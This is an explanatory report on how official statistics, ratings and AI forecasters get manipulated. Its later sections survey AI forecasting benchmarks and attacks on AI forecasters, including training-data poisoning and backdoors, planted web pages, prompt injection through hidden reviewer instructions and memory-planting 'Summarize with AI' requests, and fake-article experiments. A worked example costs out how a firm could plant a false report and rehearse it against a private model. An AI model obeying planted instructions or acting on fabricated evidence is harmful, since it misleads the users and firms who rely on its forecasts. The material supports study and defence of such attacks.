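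China rewards local officials for meeting growth targets, and those officials supply much of the data. The national statistics office knows this and marks the local figures down. Chen and colleagues think its corrections were about right until 2008, after which local exaggeration grew and the corrections did not. On this account, input manipulation by local officials misled the national office, and no one in Beijing needed to lie.

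Governments sometimes want to look poor because the World Bank reserves its cheapest loans for countries whose national income per person is below a cutoff. In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beattie (2017) reported signs that income figures bunch just under that cutoff among countries that depend heavily on aid. Similarly, Martinez's earlier draft found that autocracies exaggerated growth more once they had lost their eligibility for aid and had no further reason to seem poor. Income estimates in poor countries are so rough that an official might get below the cutoff just by choosing the most convenient of several defensible methods.

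### Pressure on the World Bank's own ranking

From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there. Governments set targets for climbing the ranking, and some lobbied the bank about their positions.

China ranked 78th out of 190 in the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the bank's board to investigate, reported that China would have ranked 85th if staff had not altered its data. While the 2018 edition was being prepared, the bank's leaders were asking member governments, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale said that the pressure on staff had come from the office of the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, who had become head of the IMF by the time WilmerHale reported, rejected that account. The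 IMF's board kept her in the job after deciding that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

Staff changed the figures, whoever gave the instruction. According to WilmerHale, managers first looked for a change of method that would help China, such as counting Hong Kong's results as part of China's, and staff then went through the existing data for answers they could make more favourable. Staff also made improper changes in the 2020 edition, which moved Saudi Arabia up one place and Azerbaijan down six.

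The bank was grading China but also wanted something from it, which put the bank in much the same position as a rating agency with an important client. No outsider detected the seven-place change, which came to light in 2020, nearly three years after publication, when employees reported irregularities internally. The bank abandoned the report in 2021.

### A dismissal in Washington

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump accused the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the report and dismissed her the same day. He offered no evidence. Such revisions happen because some employers answer the survey late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, said that commissioners don't see the numbers until staff have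 finished them.

*Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the following year. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran the bureau in the meantime. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, by 51 votes to 47.

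There is no evidence that anyone altered the figures before or after the dismissal. Under the acting commissioner, the bureau kept publishing bad news, including months of job losses and a jump in inflation. Hours before the Senate voted on Matsumoto, the bureau announced the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

The visible harm has been to trust in the data and to the bureau's ability to produce it. Private economists said they were worried about trusting the data, and in a laboratory experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, suspicion alone was enough to make people ignore good forecasts. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations of federal workers. Lack of money led it to collect fewer consumer prices and to stop publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It collected no household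 data during a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that October. Smaller samples make estimates noisier, and the larger errors give politicians more to criticize.

Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that the bureau would announce it beforehand. That promise depends on career staff being able to refuse a change. The administration is moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees into a category with weaker job protection. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Reuters she fears the move will include staff at the statistical agencies, who produce numbers that affect policy but don't make policy.

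### How each method gets noticed

Governments can produce a more convenient number by falsifying data, changing a definition, making optimistic assumptions or removing staff. These methods differ a lot in how easy they are to notice and in what an observer can then prove.

| Method | Example | What exposes it | What remains hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified data | Argentina's price index, China's place in *Doing Business* | An independent measurement, or an insider who talks | Who ordered it |
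| Changed definition | Counting Hong Kong as part of China | The published methods, if anyone reads them | Whether the aim was to change the result |
| Optimistic assumptions | Euro members' deficit forecasts | Years of forecasts from many countries | Whether any one forecast was dishonest |
| Removed staff | The US labour statistics commissioner | The news, the same day | Whether later figures changed |

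It can be hard to tell whether a government has changed a definition to manipulate a figure, because many such changes are improvements. Argentina had sold securities that paid out only if economic growth passed a certain level. In 2014 it switched GDP to a more recent base year and announced growth of 3.0% for 2013, slightly too little to trigger a payment. Economists had been calling for better GDP figures for years, and the new series may well have been more accurate. Holders of the securities sued, and in 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The judge based the ruling on the contract and did not need to decide why the statisticians had changed the base year.

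Optimistic assumptions are probably the safest way for a government to mislead, because nobody can tell from a single forecast whether the forecasters believed it. Frankel and Schreger needed 243 one-year forecasts to establish a pattern, and by the time such a pattern is visible, the ministers responsible have usually left office. This difficulty is part of the reason the EU has debated fiscal councils for more than a decade.

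Outside measurements are getting cheaper, which should make falsifying data riskier. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that if investors and researchers routinely corrected official GDP using satellite data, governments might improve their statistics to avoid the correction. Martinez's finding about trade and public investment suggests that governments might instead move the exaggeration to figures that outsiders can't check against satellite data or trading partners' records.

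All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody caught, and those are mostly large. Argentina was hiding more than ten percentage points of inflation a year. A government that pays out $1 trillion a year in inflation-linked pensions would save $5 billion in the first year if it understated inflation by half a percentage point, and supermarket websites and night lights are too imprecise to reveal a gap that small. We would lack proof against most countries whether their statistics were honest or modestly manipulated. Greece and Argentina had creditors and an international lender with money at risk and the standing to demand explanations. A government that borrows mainly from its own citizens faces fewer people who can insist on seeing how it calculated its figures.

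## How far do governments and firms rely on AI forecasts, and what should we expect?

Few people would try to manipulate AI forecasts that nobody used. Until recently there was little reason to use them, because skilled human forecasters were clearly better. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up, and some investment firms now act on their AI systems' predictions. There is much less evidence that governments use AI forecasts.

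### Roughly level with the best humans

Metaculus, the forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI "bots" answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it chose for their record. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for ten bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores

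100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

so zero means the two teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Roughly speaking, where the Pros gave the true outcome 60%, the bots gave it 49% in 2025 and 59.8% by summer 2026.

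The remaining gap could easily be luck, but it could also be real, because the spring comparison covered only 99 questions and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4. In the summer tournament, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so many of them must be much worse than the top ten.

ForecastBench, another ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, put the best model's average squared error at 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have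 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have answered newer questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that the comparison gets less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

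Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and most entrants see the current price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score someone would get by repeating that price. According to Epoch AI, a score of 100 on ForecastBench's scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
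|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price available to them. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close and probably do add information beyond the price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a system built by the hedge fund Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from a heavily traded market, the system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

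AI forecasts often depend on market prices, so anyone who distorts a price may distort the AI forecast too. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation for April 2026, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A forecast that relies this heavily on market prices can't be used as an independent check on whether those prices are distorted.

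### When the answer leaks into the test

Metaculus and ForecastBench ask about events that haven't happened yet. Developers who don't want to wait months for results often use past events instead and try to hide what happened next, which is difficult. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for about 390 past questions and limited the results to pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some publishers had updated old articles, and others had put links to recent news beside them.

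El Lahib and colleagues then gave an AI model different sets of pages for 93 of these questions. With about 74 clean pages per question, the model's average squared error was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With about five pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, the error was 0.108. A developer who didn't notice the leak would have overestimated the model's forecasting ability.

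A model may also have read about the outcome in training, and even a vague memory can improve its score a lot. Suppose an honest forecast would be 60% for something that did happen, and a vague memory raises it to 80%. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer. Developers usually check for this by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after the end of its training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check can't distinguish memory of outcomes from legitimate knowledge of recent events. Four of five leading models failed it on questions they couldn't have memorised.

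Live tests avoid leaks but still may not predict how well a system will do at work. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, a paper on company takeovers, warns that tests on mixed topics may overstate how ready AI forecasters are for specialist jobs. Live tests also measure accuracy when few people have any reason to deceive the forecaster. For example, nobody had much to gain by planting false evidence about Tesla's deliveries to fool a Metaculus bot. The results may therefore overstate how accurate a system will be once it influences large sums of money.

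### Advice, and numbers that trigger trades

Bridgewater is the clearest example of a firm that relies on AI forecasts. In 2024 it opened a $2 billion fund that used machine learning to make decisions, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic among its tools (Fortune, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, 2024). People still managed risk, acquired the data and carried out the trades, according to Hedgeweek. Bridgewater now says on its AI research group's page, *AIA Labs*, that its AI systems "manage billions of dollars". Its legal notice allows it to use AI tools directly for investment decisions, but doesn't specify how often it does so without a person's approval. Bridgewater also gives its human investors an AI research assistant, which only advises them.

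Other firms are more cautious. A spokesperson for the asset manager Franklin Templeton said the firm doesn't bet on events itself but feeds prediction-market prices to an AI analyst that informs its investment views (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). AQR, a large quantitative fund, said it was exploring whether its models could trade these markets. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose from $623 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October, but that total doesn't separate AI from human traders. Sports and combination bets made up about 85% of all trading on the exchange in the month to 20 November, and finance and economics made up less than 1%.

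Small investors can already automate every step from forecast to trade. In September 2026 the investing app Public launched AI agents that turn a customer's request into fixed rules (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). A rule may send an alert when the odds on Kalshi change, or buy or sell an investment automatically. The customer approves each rule once, before it runs.

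A customer who gets an alert can ask why the odds moved before trading, but an automatic sale leaves no time for that. Suppose the rule is to sell all shares in a drug company if the chance of regulatory approval drops below 40%. A fall from 70% to 65% wouldn't trigger a sale, but a fall from 42% to 37% would. Because that chance is a market price, someone who pushes it below 40% for a minute can set off real trades in the shares, even if other bettors then correct it.

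Some AI systems trade on their own forecasts. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests AI models by giving them real money to trade on live prediction markets without human involvement. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by the founder of an AI forecasting company that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He was describing his own product, and even if the claim is true, we would hear less from founders whose bots lost money.

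Astral Codex Ten describes hopes for how governments might use AI forecasts, such as defence analysts quoting them when comparing fighter jet designs, but gives no actual cases. Intelligence agencies would have good reason to keep such use secret, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that they don't use AI forecasts. But AI forecasts don't yet seem to have anything like the legal force that insurance rules give to credit ratings.

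AI forecasts are likely to spread because they are cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, whereas a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. At $8 per forecast, a firm can ask about all its suppliers, including obscure ones it would never have commissioned a report on.

### Where manipulation should show up first

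If AI forecasters behave like the older kinds, we can say roughly where to look for manipulation. Nobody has yet tested these expectations on AI, and some rest on better evidence than others.

Attacks should cluster near decision thresholds. Bitcoin trading late in a five-minute bet rose almost four times as much when the bet was nearly even as when it wasn't. Evidence from other forecasters is weaker, since Frankel and Schreger couldn't show that the 3% deficit limit itself caused a jump in optimism. For AI, a researcher could study a lender that refuses anyone whose forecast chance of default is above 10%. If the forecasts are honest, the number of applicants should change smoothly around 10%. Unusually many applicants at 9% and few at 11% would be suspicious, especially if more than 9% of the first group later defaulted.

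Forecasts on questions with few sources should attract more attempts at manipulation. Somebody apparently needed to warm only one thermometer to win a weather bet in Paris, and autocracies seem to exaggerate the parts of GDP that outsiders can't check. We therefore expect more false evidence about a small private company's finances than about the next decision by the US Federal Reserve. An auditor could test this by removing each source in turn and rerunning the forecast, then checking whether false claims are more common where removing a single source changes the forecast a lot.

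Manipulation is also likely to increase once a rule relies on the forecast. Moody's ratings got worse after 1975, but all three big agencies gained official status at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether that status was the cause. A regulator that adopted an AI forecast could test this much more cleanly by first applying the rule to a random half of the firms it supervises. If the forecasts became too favourable only for those firms, the rule would be the likely reason.

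Slow detection should also help manipulators. European governments' budget forecasts were more over-optimistic at longer horizons, although honest errors also tend to grow with time. A fair test would compare forecasts over the same horizon from people who gain from a high number and people who don't. The relevant delay is between the decision and the discovery of the lie. An afternoon is long enough to affect an automatic trade, while a borrower with a ten-year loan has more to gain if the lie goes undetected for longer.

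Finally, we should expect quiet influence by people with some power over an AI forecaster to be more common than open attacks by outsiders. The best-documented distortions of ratings and official statistics mostly involved people with such power, such as a customer who could go to another agency or a minister who could remove a statistician. These people can tilt many forecasts a little and give a respectable reason each time. Prediction markets had more trouble with outsiders, but an AI forecaster is more like a rating agency because it has an owner and paying customers.

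Researchers could test this by comparing several companies' models on questions where one of the companies has a stake, and checking whether that company's forecasts differ from the rest in the direction that suits it. Counting reported incidents would be a bad test, because a company is more likely to report a planted web page than to admit tilting its own model.

### What it costs to fool everyone at once

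Suppose a shop chain buys its stock on credit and owes each supplier $100,000 throughout the year. The suppliers ask an AI forecaster how likely the chain is to go bankrupt within a year, and add their expected loss to what they charge. Without manipulation, the forecast would be 12%. The chain spends $20,000 to plant a false report about a rich new investor, which lowers the forecast to 7%. Each supplier now expects to lose $7,000 instead of $12,000, so it charges $5,000 less.

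| | One supplier uses the forecast | 200 suppliers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain's saving over the year | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of the false report | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chain's result before any penalty | −$15,000 | +$980,000 |

The attack breaks even at four suppliers. These figures assume that all the suppliers consult the same forecaster while the report is online, fix their prices for a year, adjust them fully to the forecast and would recover nothing in a bankruptcy. If they adjusted half as much, the chain would still make $480,000. Fooling 200 separate analysts at $20,000 each would cost $4 million, four times what the chain could save.

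The attacker must also account for the expected penalty, which rises with the number of users because more people might notice the lie. If the penalty is $5 million and each of 200 suppliers independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the lie, the chance that at least one exposes it is 18%, and the chain's expected profit falls to about $73,000. If each supplier's chance is 2 in 1,000, the chain would lose money on average. But suppliers who all get the same answer can't detect the lie by comparing answers, so the chance of exposure may grow much more slowly than the number of users.

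A credit rating or a newspaper story can also mislead many people at once. One difference with AI is that forecasters that look like competitors may share the same weakness. If a supplier buys a second opinion, it may come from the same model and rely on the same false report. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, the ten highest-ranked bot makers who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Most of Metaculus's own bots got their news from one service.

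An attacker can also rehearse against an AI forecaster, whereas a trader who tries to push a market price has to do it in public and with real money. The chain can run a similar AI system privately, show it a draft of the false report and keep rewriting until the forecast moves. Alur and colleagues found that individual forecasts vary a lot from one run to the next, so the chain would have to test each draft many times. If the answers typically vary by 10 points, 64 runs with the report and 64 without would be enough to detect a 5-point effect fairly reliably. At $8 a run, that test would cost about $1,000.

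Also, no one automatically profits by correcting the AI's forecast, as a trader in a prediction market can by correcting a price. A supplier that doubts the forecast can raise its own prices, but gets nothing for warning the other 199. Like LIBOR's victims, each supplier loses too little to pay for much of an investigation, in this case only $5,000. A rival forecaster might gain customers by being right, but perhaps only after the chain has gone bankrupt.

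However, the other pages a model reads can weaken the effect of a false report. El Lahib and colleagues' model did slightly worse when given only the two or three pages that revealed an answer than when given about five that included strong hints. They think the extra pages kept the model from overreacting to one misleading passage. Bridgewater's system runs several forecasts and has another AI agent look up facts where they disagree. Alur and colleagues found this worked better than asking a model to merge the forecasts, because the model then gave too much weight to outlying opinions. Reading more pages helps less if many websites have copied the same false report, and a small company may have only a handful of pages written about it.

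The company that runs the forecaster can also test a suspect report by deleting it, rerunning the forecast and seeing what changes. A human analyst who has already read the report can't do this. If the company keeps logs, it can find every customer whose answer relied on the report and send them a correction. Acting quickly can make the lie unprofitable. If the suppliers updated their prices every week and the company removed the report after one week, the chain would save only about $19,000, less than it paid for the lie.

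This works best when somebody already suspects a particular source. Testing each of 212 sources with 64 runs at $8 each would cost about $109,000, which is reasonable when $1 million is at stake but far too much for a supplier with $5,000 to lose. Removing sources in batches would be cheaper, but even without manipulation the forecast would then change because the model would be missing evidence it needed.

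## Can outsiders feed an AI forecaster false evidence?

Experiments show that outsiders can mislead an AI forecaster with false evidence. In tests on recent models, placing one fake news article among genuine ones was usually enough to reverse a forecast. Researchers have mostly added their fakes to private collections of news, so it is less clear how often a planted article would reach a forecaster that searches the live web. People have also planted text for public chatbots to find, but those cases involved things like product recommendations and political claims, so they don't necessarily show that planted text can change a forecast.

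### Poisoning the training data

*Data poisoning* means planting material in the text used to train a model. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, so anyone who publishes there has some chance of getting material into it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of planted documents however large the training text is, rather than a fixed share of it. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and about 250 planted documents were enough to poison the model at every size, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

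Those documents taught the models a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the models produced gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt. Teaching a model to do this is probably much easier than changing its forecasts. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other document teaches the model a different response. A false claim that a well-known company is close to bankruptcy would have to compete with all the accurate information about that company in the training data. We can't infer from the gibberish result how many documents that would take.

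The attacker also has to publish the false evidence months before the model comes into use, perhaps before anyone has thought of the forecasting question. Poisoning therefore suits a long-running aim, such as making a government look stable, better than a short-term one, such as changing next month's bankruptcy forecast.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that few people read, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly on subjects that reputable sources hardly covered. NewsGuard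 had asked about false claims that the network was known to spread, so its figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Both studies counted false statements in chatbots' answers and didn't measure whether the probabilities in AI forecasts changed.

### Planting pages for a search to find

Publishing a page for an AI system's web search to find works much faster. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes how he got ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries to repeat a lie by publishing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for that topic, so his page had little competition. A fake page about a small private company might also have little competition.

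Planted text can reach AI systems even on popular topics, because they often rely on the same few pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested AI agents that run many searches and then write a report. On subjects such as investment advice, the agents kept returning to the same pages on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, which the public can edit or post on. Adding as few as 13 words to one page could lead the agents to retrieve the planted text in 57–76% of runs and cite it in 38–51% of reports. These figures don't measure how far the text would move a forecast probability, since a report can cite a page without changing its conclusion.

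### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in a document as if the user had written it. Planting such an instruction is called *prompt injection*. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions, some in white text or tiny type, for AI reviewers to praise the paper. The count doesn't show whether any paper got a better review. A company could try the same trick in the accounts it sends to lenders.

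Companies are also trying to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, and says their effectiveness differs between assistants and has changed over time. A planted note might also make the assistant's later forecasts about the company too favourable, but the number of attempts is not evidence that this happens.

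False news may be a better way to manipulate a system designed to react to news than false instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent read market data and news about 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Text containing new instructions changed 14% of its decisions, while false information changed 62%. The agent's developers had told it to trade on news, so false news could change its decisions without overriding its instructions.

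### One fake article among genuine ones

In a few experiments, researchers gave a model a question, some genuine news and a fake article, then compared its forecast with the one it made without the fake article. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested recent models from five companies. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

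| Experiment | Models | Questions | Genuine evidence available | Effect of one fake article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Stadie, stocks | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | 183 | Four news passages | 82% of opposing forecasts switched sides |
| Zhang and Stadie, prediction markets | The same three and Grok 4.20 | 308 | Four news passages | 74% of opposing forecasts switched sides |
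| Lu and Zhang | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | News found by its own search | 56% of opposing forecasts switched sides; average shift of 13 points |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 489 | News articles | Model adopted the false evidence on 84% of questions |

An "opposing" forecast pointed in the opposite direction from the fake article before the article was introduced. A forecast on a yes-or-no question switches sides when it crosses 50%, and a stock forecast switches when it changes from a rise to a fall or the reverse.

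Some forecasts would have switched anyway, because models give different answers from run to run. When Zhang and Stadie repeated the stock questions without a fake article, 17% of opposing forecasts switched. They also replaced the fake article with a genuine one that the system hadn't already found. This changed 22% of the decisions a user would have based on the stock forecasts, compared with 64% for the fake article.

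A true report of an equally dramatic event might have moved the forecasts as far as the fake articles did. The fakes reported events invented to push the forecast one way, and Zhang and Stadie rejected any fake article about a stock that didn't change a separate test model's forecast. The genuine articles were ordinary news.

Counting how many forecasts switch sides is a crude measure, because a move from 49% to 51% counts as much as one from 10% to 90%. Many of the original stock forecasts were also too close to zero to act on. But Zhang and Stadie looked separately at 83 questions where the original forecast was large enough to act on and pointed the opposite way from the fake article, and a single fake article still reversed about 76% of those forecasts.

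Lu and Zhang found that one fake article shifted the forecaster's probability by 13 points, and ten shifted it by 27. But the forecaster was poor even without fake articles. With genuine news alone, its average squared error was 0.25, the same as from answering 50% every time. Only 15% of the questions resolved "Yes", so answering 15% every time would have halved the error. These results are better evidence of how small models overreact to news than of what a good forecaster would do.

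### When is it reasonable to believe the report?

A forecaster should react to news. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, the model estimated a 15% chance that Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. After receiving five fake articles, it raised its estimate to 95%. One article reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, and 95% would have been a sensible estimate if that had been true.

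Fake reports of a bankruptcy can fool an AI forecaster that ignores how strange it would be for only a few obscure articles to report a real one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company has just filed for bankruptcy. If it has, somebody will certainly report it. If it hasn't, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody publishes a fake report. A forecaster that sees one report and looks no further should put the chance of bankruptcy at 98%.

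Suppose the forecaster then finds that no other outlet has the story. If a real bankruptcy had only a 1% chance of being reported by just one outlet, the right forecast falls to about 34%. If fakes are also ten times as common, perhaps because more people now act on the forecast, it falls to 5%, which is where it stood before the article. The same article deserves less weight as the forecaster becomes more influential, much as a university should trust test scores less when more depends on them.

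In their written reasoning, the models in Zhang and Stadie's experiment questioned whether the reported event was real only about 4–6% of the time. When asked directly whether a single passage was fake, they flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine news, since they had no way to look up events that happened after their training ended. They did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was fake, picking the right one 94% of the time, but a forecaster never gets that hint in normal use.

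In Lu and Zhang's tests, the same five articles moved forecasts by 21 or 22 points whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. Wang and Saxena's trading agent did respond to signs of credibility within the text. For one stock, the agent stopped reacting to a fake report of a chief executive's arrest when they removed either the quoted source or the urgent wording. Responding to such signs gives little protection, because anyone can write a source into a fake article.

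### Would the forecaster find the article?

In the experiments above, Zhang and Stadie placed the fake where the model was sure to read it. They also added it to a collection of real news and let each system search the collection. A simple system that searched once rarely found it. They then used published descriptions to rebuild two leading forecasting systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok-based system. The rebuilt systems ran many searches for each question and found the fake about nine times in ten.

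| Type of question | Simple system: found the fake | Simple system: switched sides | AIA Forecaster: found the fake | AIA Forecaster: switched sides | Grok system: found the fake | Grok system: switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic data | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

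The "switched sides" columns include forecasts that would have changed anyway. For the simple system on stocks, that explains most of the 33%.

Thorough searching helps a system forecast well, but it also makes the system more likely to find a planted article. Reading more does weaken the fake's effect. Each of the AIA Forecaster's agents read about 22 passages, and the fake changed 39% of their decisions, compared with 60% for a system that read only five. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of reading. When Zhang and Stadie made sure the two large systems read the fake, both switched sides more than 90% of the time on stock questions if they were running Grok 4.20, and 54% to 60% of the time with the other three models.

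The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor, an AI agent that reviews the forecasts. In 29% of the attacked runs, it noted that the story came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the average forecast only when it was highly confident. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the average 15 times out of 180, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the fake story.

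A collection of 3,000 to 4,500 short passages is tiny compared with the web, so these systems may have found the fake more easily than real-world systems would. Lu and Zhang's results suggest that a large collection alone doesn't protect a forecaster. Their search covered 17.4 million news articles and still retrieved 84% of the fakes, but they too inserted the fakes directly. Neither experiment tested whether a commercial search engine would list a new article from an unknown site and rank it highly. Germain's page did get through, but almost no other pages competed with it on its subject.

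### Contrary evidence

Zhang and Stadie gave models two fake articles with opposing arguments, expecting more cautious forecasts. The models identified the conflict in 83% of their written explanations, but none of those explanations was tentative about the direction. The forecasts were typically almost twice as large as those made without a fake article. They followed the original fake article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when it was the only one. An opponent's fake article would therefore make it harder for an attacker to get a particular answer, but the user would still get a confident forecast based on invented news.

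A more realistic test would include a genuine denial, but none of these experiments does. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines, and their strongest fake still worked every time on the three stocks they tried. But those headlines were general market commentary, and Wang and Saxena left testing true reports that contradict the fake to future work. Denials matter to human traders. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2021 hoax in which a fake press release about a deal with Walmart raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% before Walmart denied it.

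A market price can also serve as contrary evidence. Prediction-market traders gave Tether's insolvency a 9% chance, but Lu and Zhang's forecasters didn't see that number. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) always showed models the current price. They tested the models on 111 prediction markets about the war in Ukraine, using only genuine news. On questions about territory, English-language news and commentary pushed three models' forecasts 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points towards Russian gains. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias.

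That shift is far smaller than the ones fake articles caused, but the comparison doesn't fairly test whether prices protect a forecaster. The models were predicting the market's own price up to a week ahead, so staying close to the current price was usually right. Slanted news is also weaker evidence than an invented bankruptcy.

### Would the attack show up in the record?

An attack can change an AI forecaster's predictions without lowering its average accuracy. In Zhang and Stadie's stock experiment, accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the fake article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way. The fakes were right about half the time, so the two effects largely cancelled out and average accuracy barely changed, going from 48% to 52%.

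This depends on the attacker not knowing the answer. Someone who plants good news about a company they know to be failing will be wrong much more than half the time, and the forecaster's record on that company should suffer. The stock forecasts were also already no better than coin tosses, so they had little accuracy to lose. But a user would still need many resolved questions about the same company to notice the drop, and bankruptcy would usually provide only one.

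The effect was weaker for more distant events. On 37 stocks, a fake article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts but only 54% of opposing thirty-day ones. In prediction markets, the effect should be stronger for more distant events, but an AI forecaster may reasonably give one news story less weight when predicting a price a month away.

### From forecasts to trades

OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024 and much better models have since replaced it, so Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two other OpenAI models, using five stocks. False information changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 ignored a fake report of a chief executive's arrest when it had no position in the stock, but often acted on the report when it had one.

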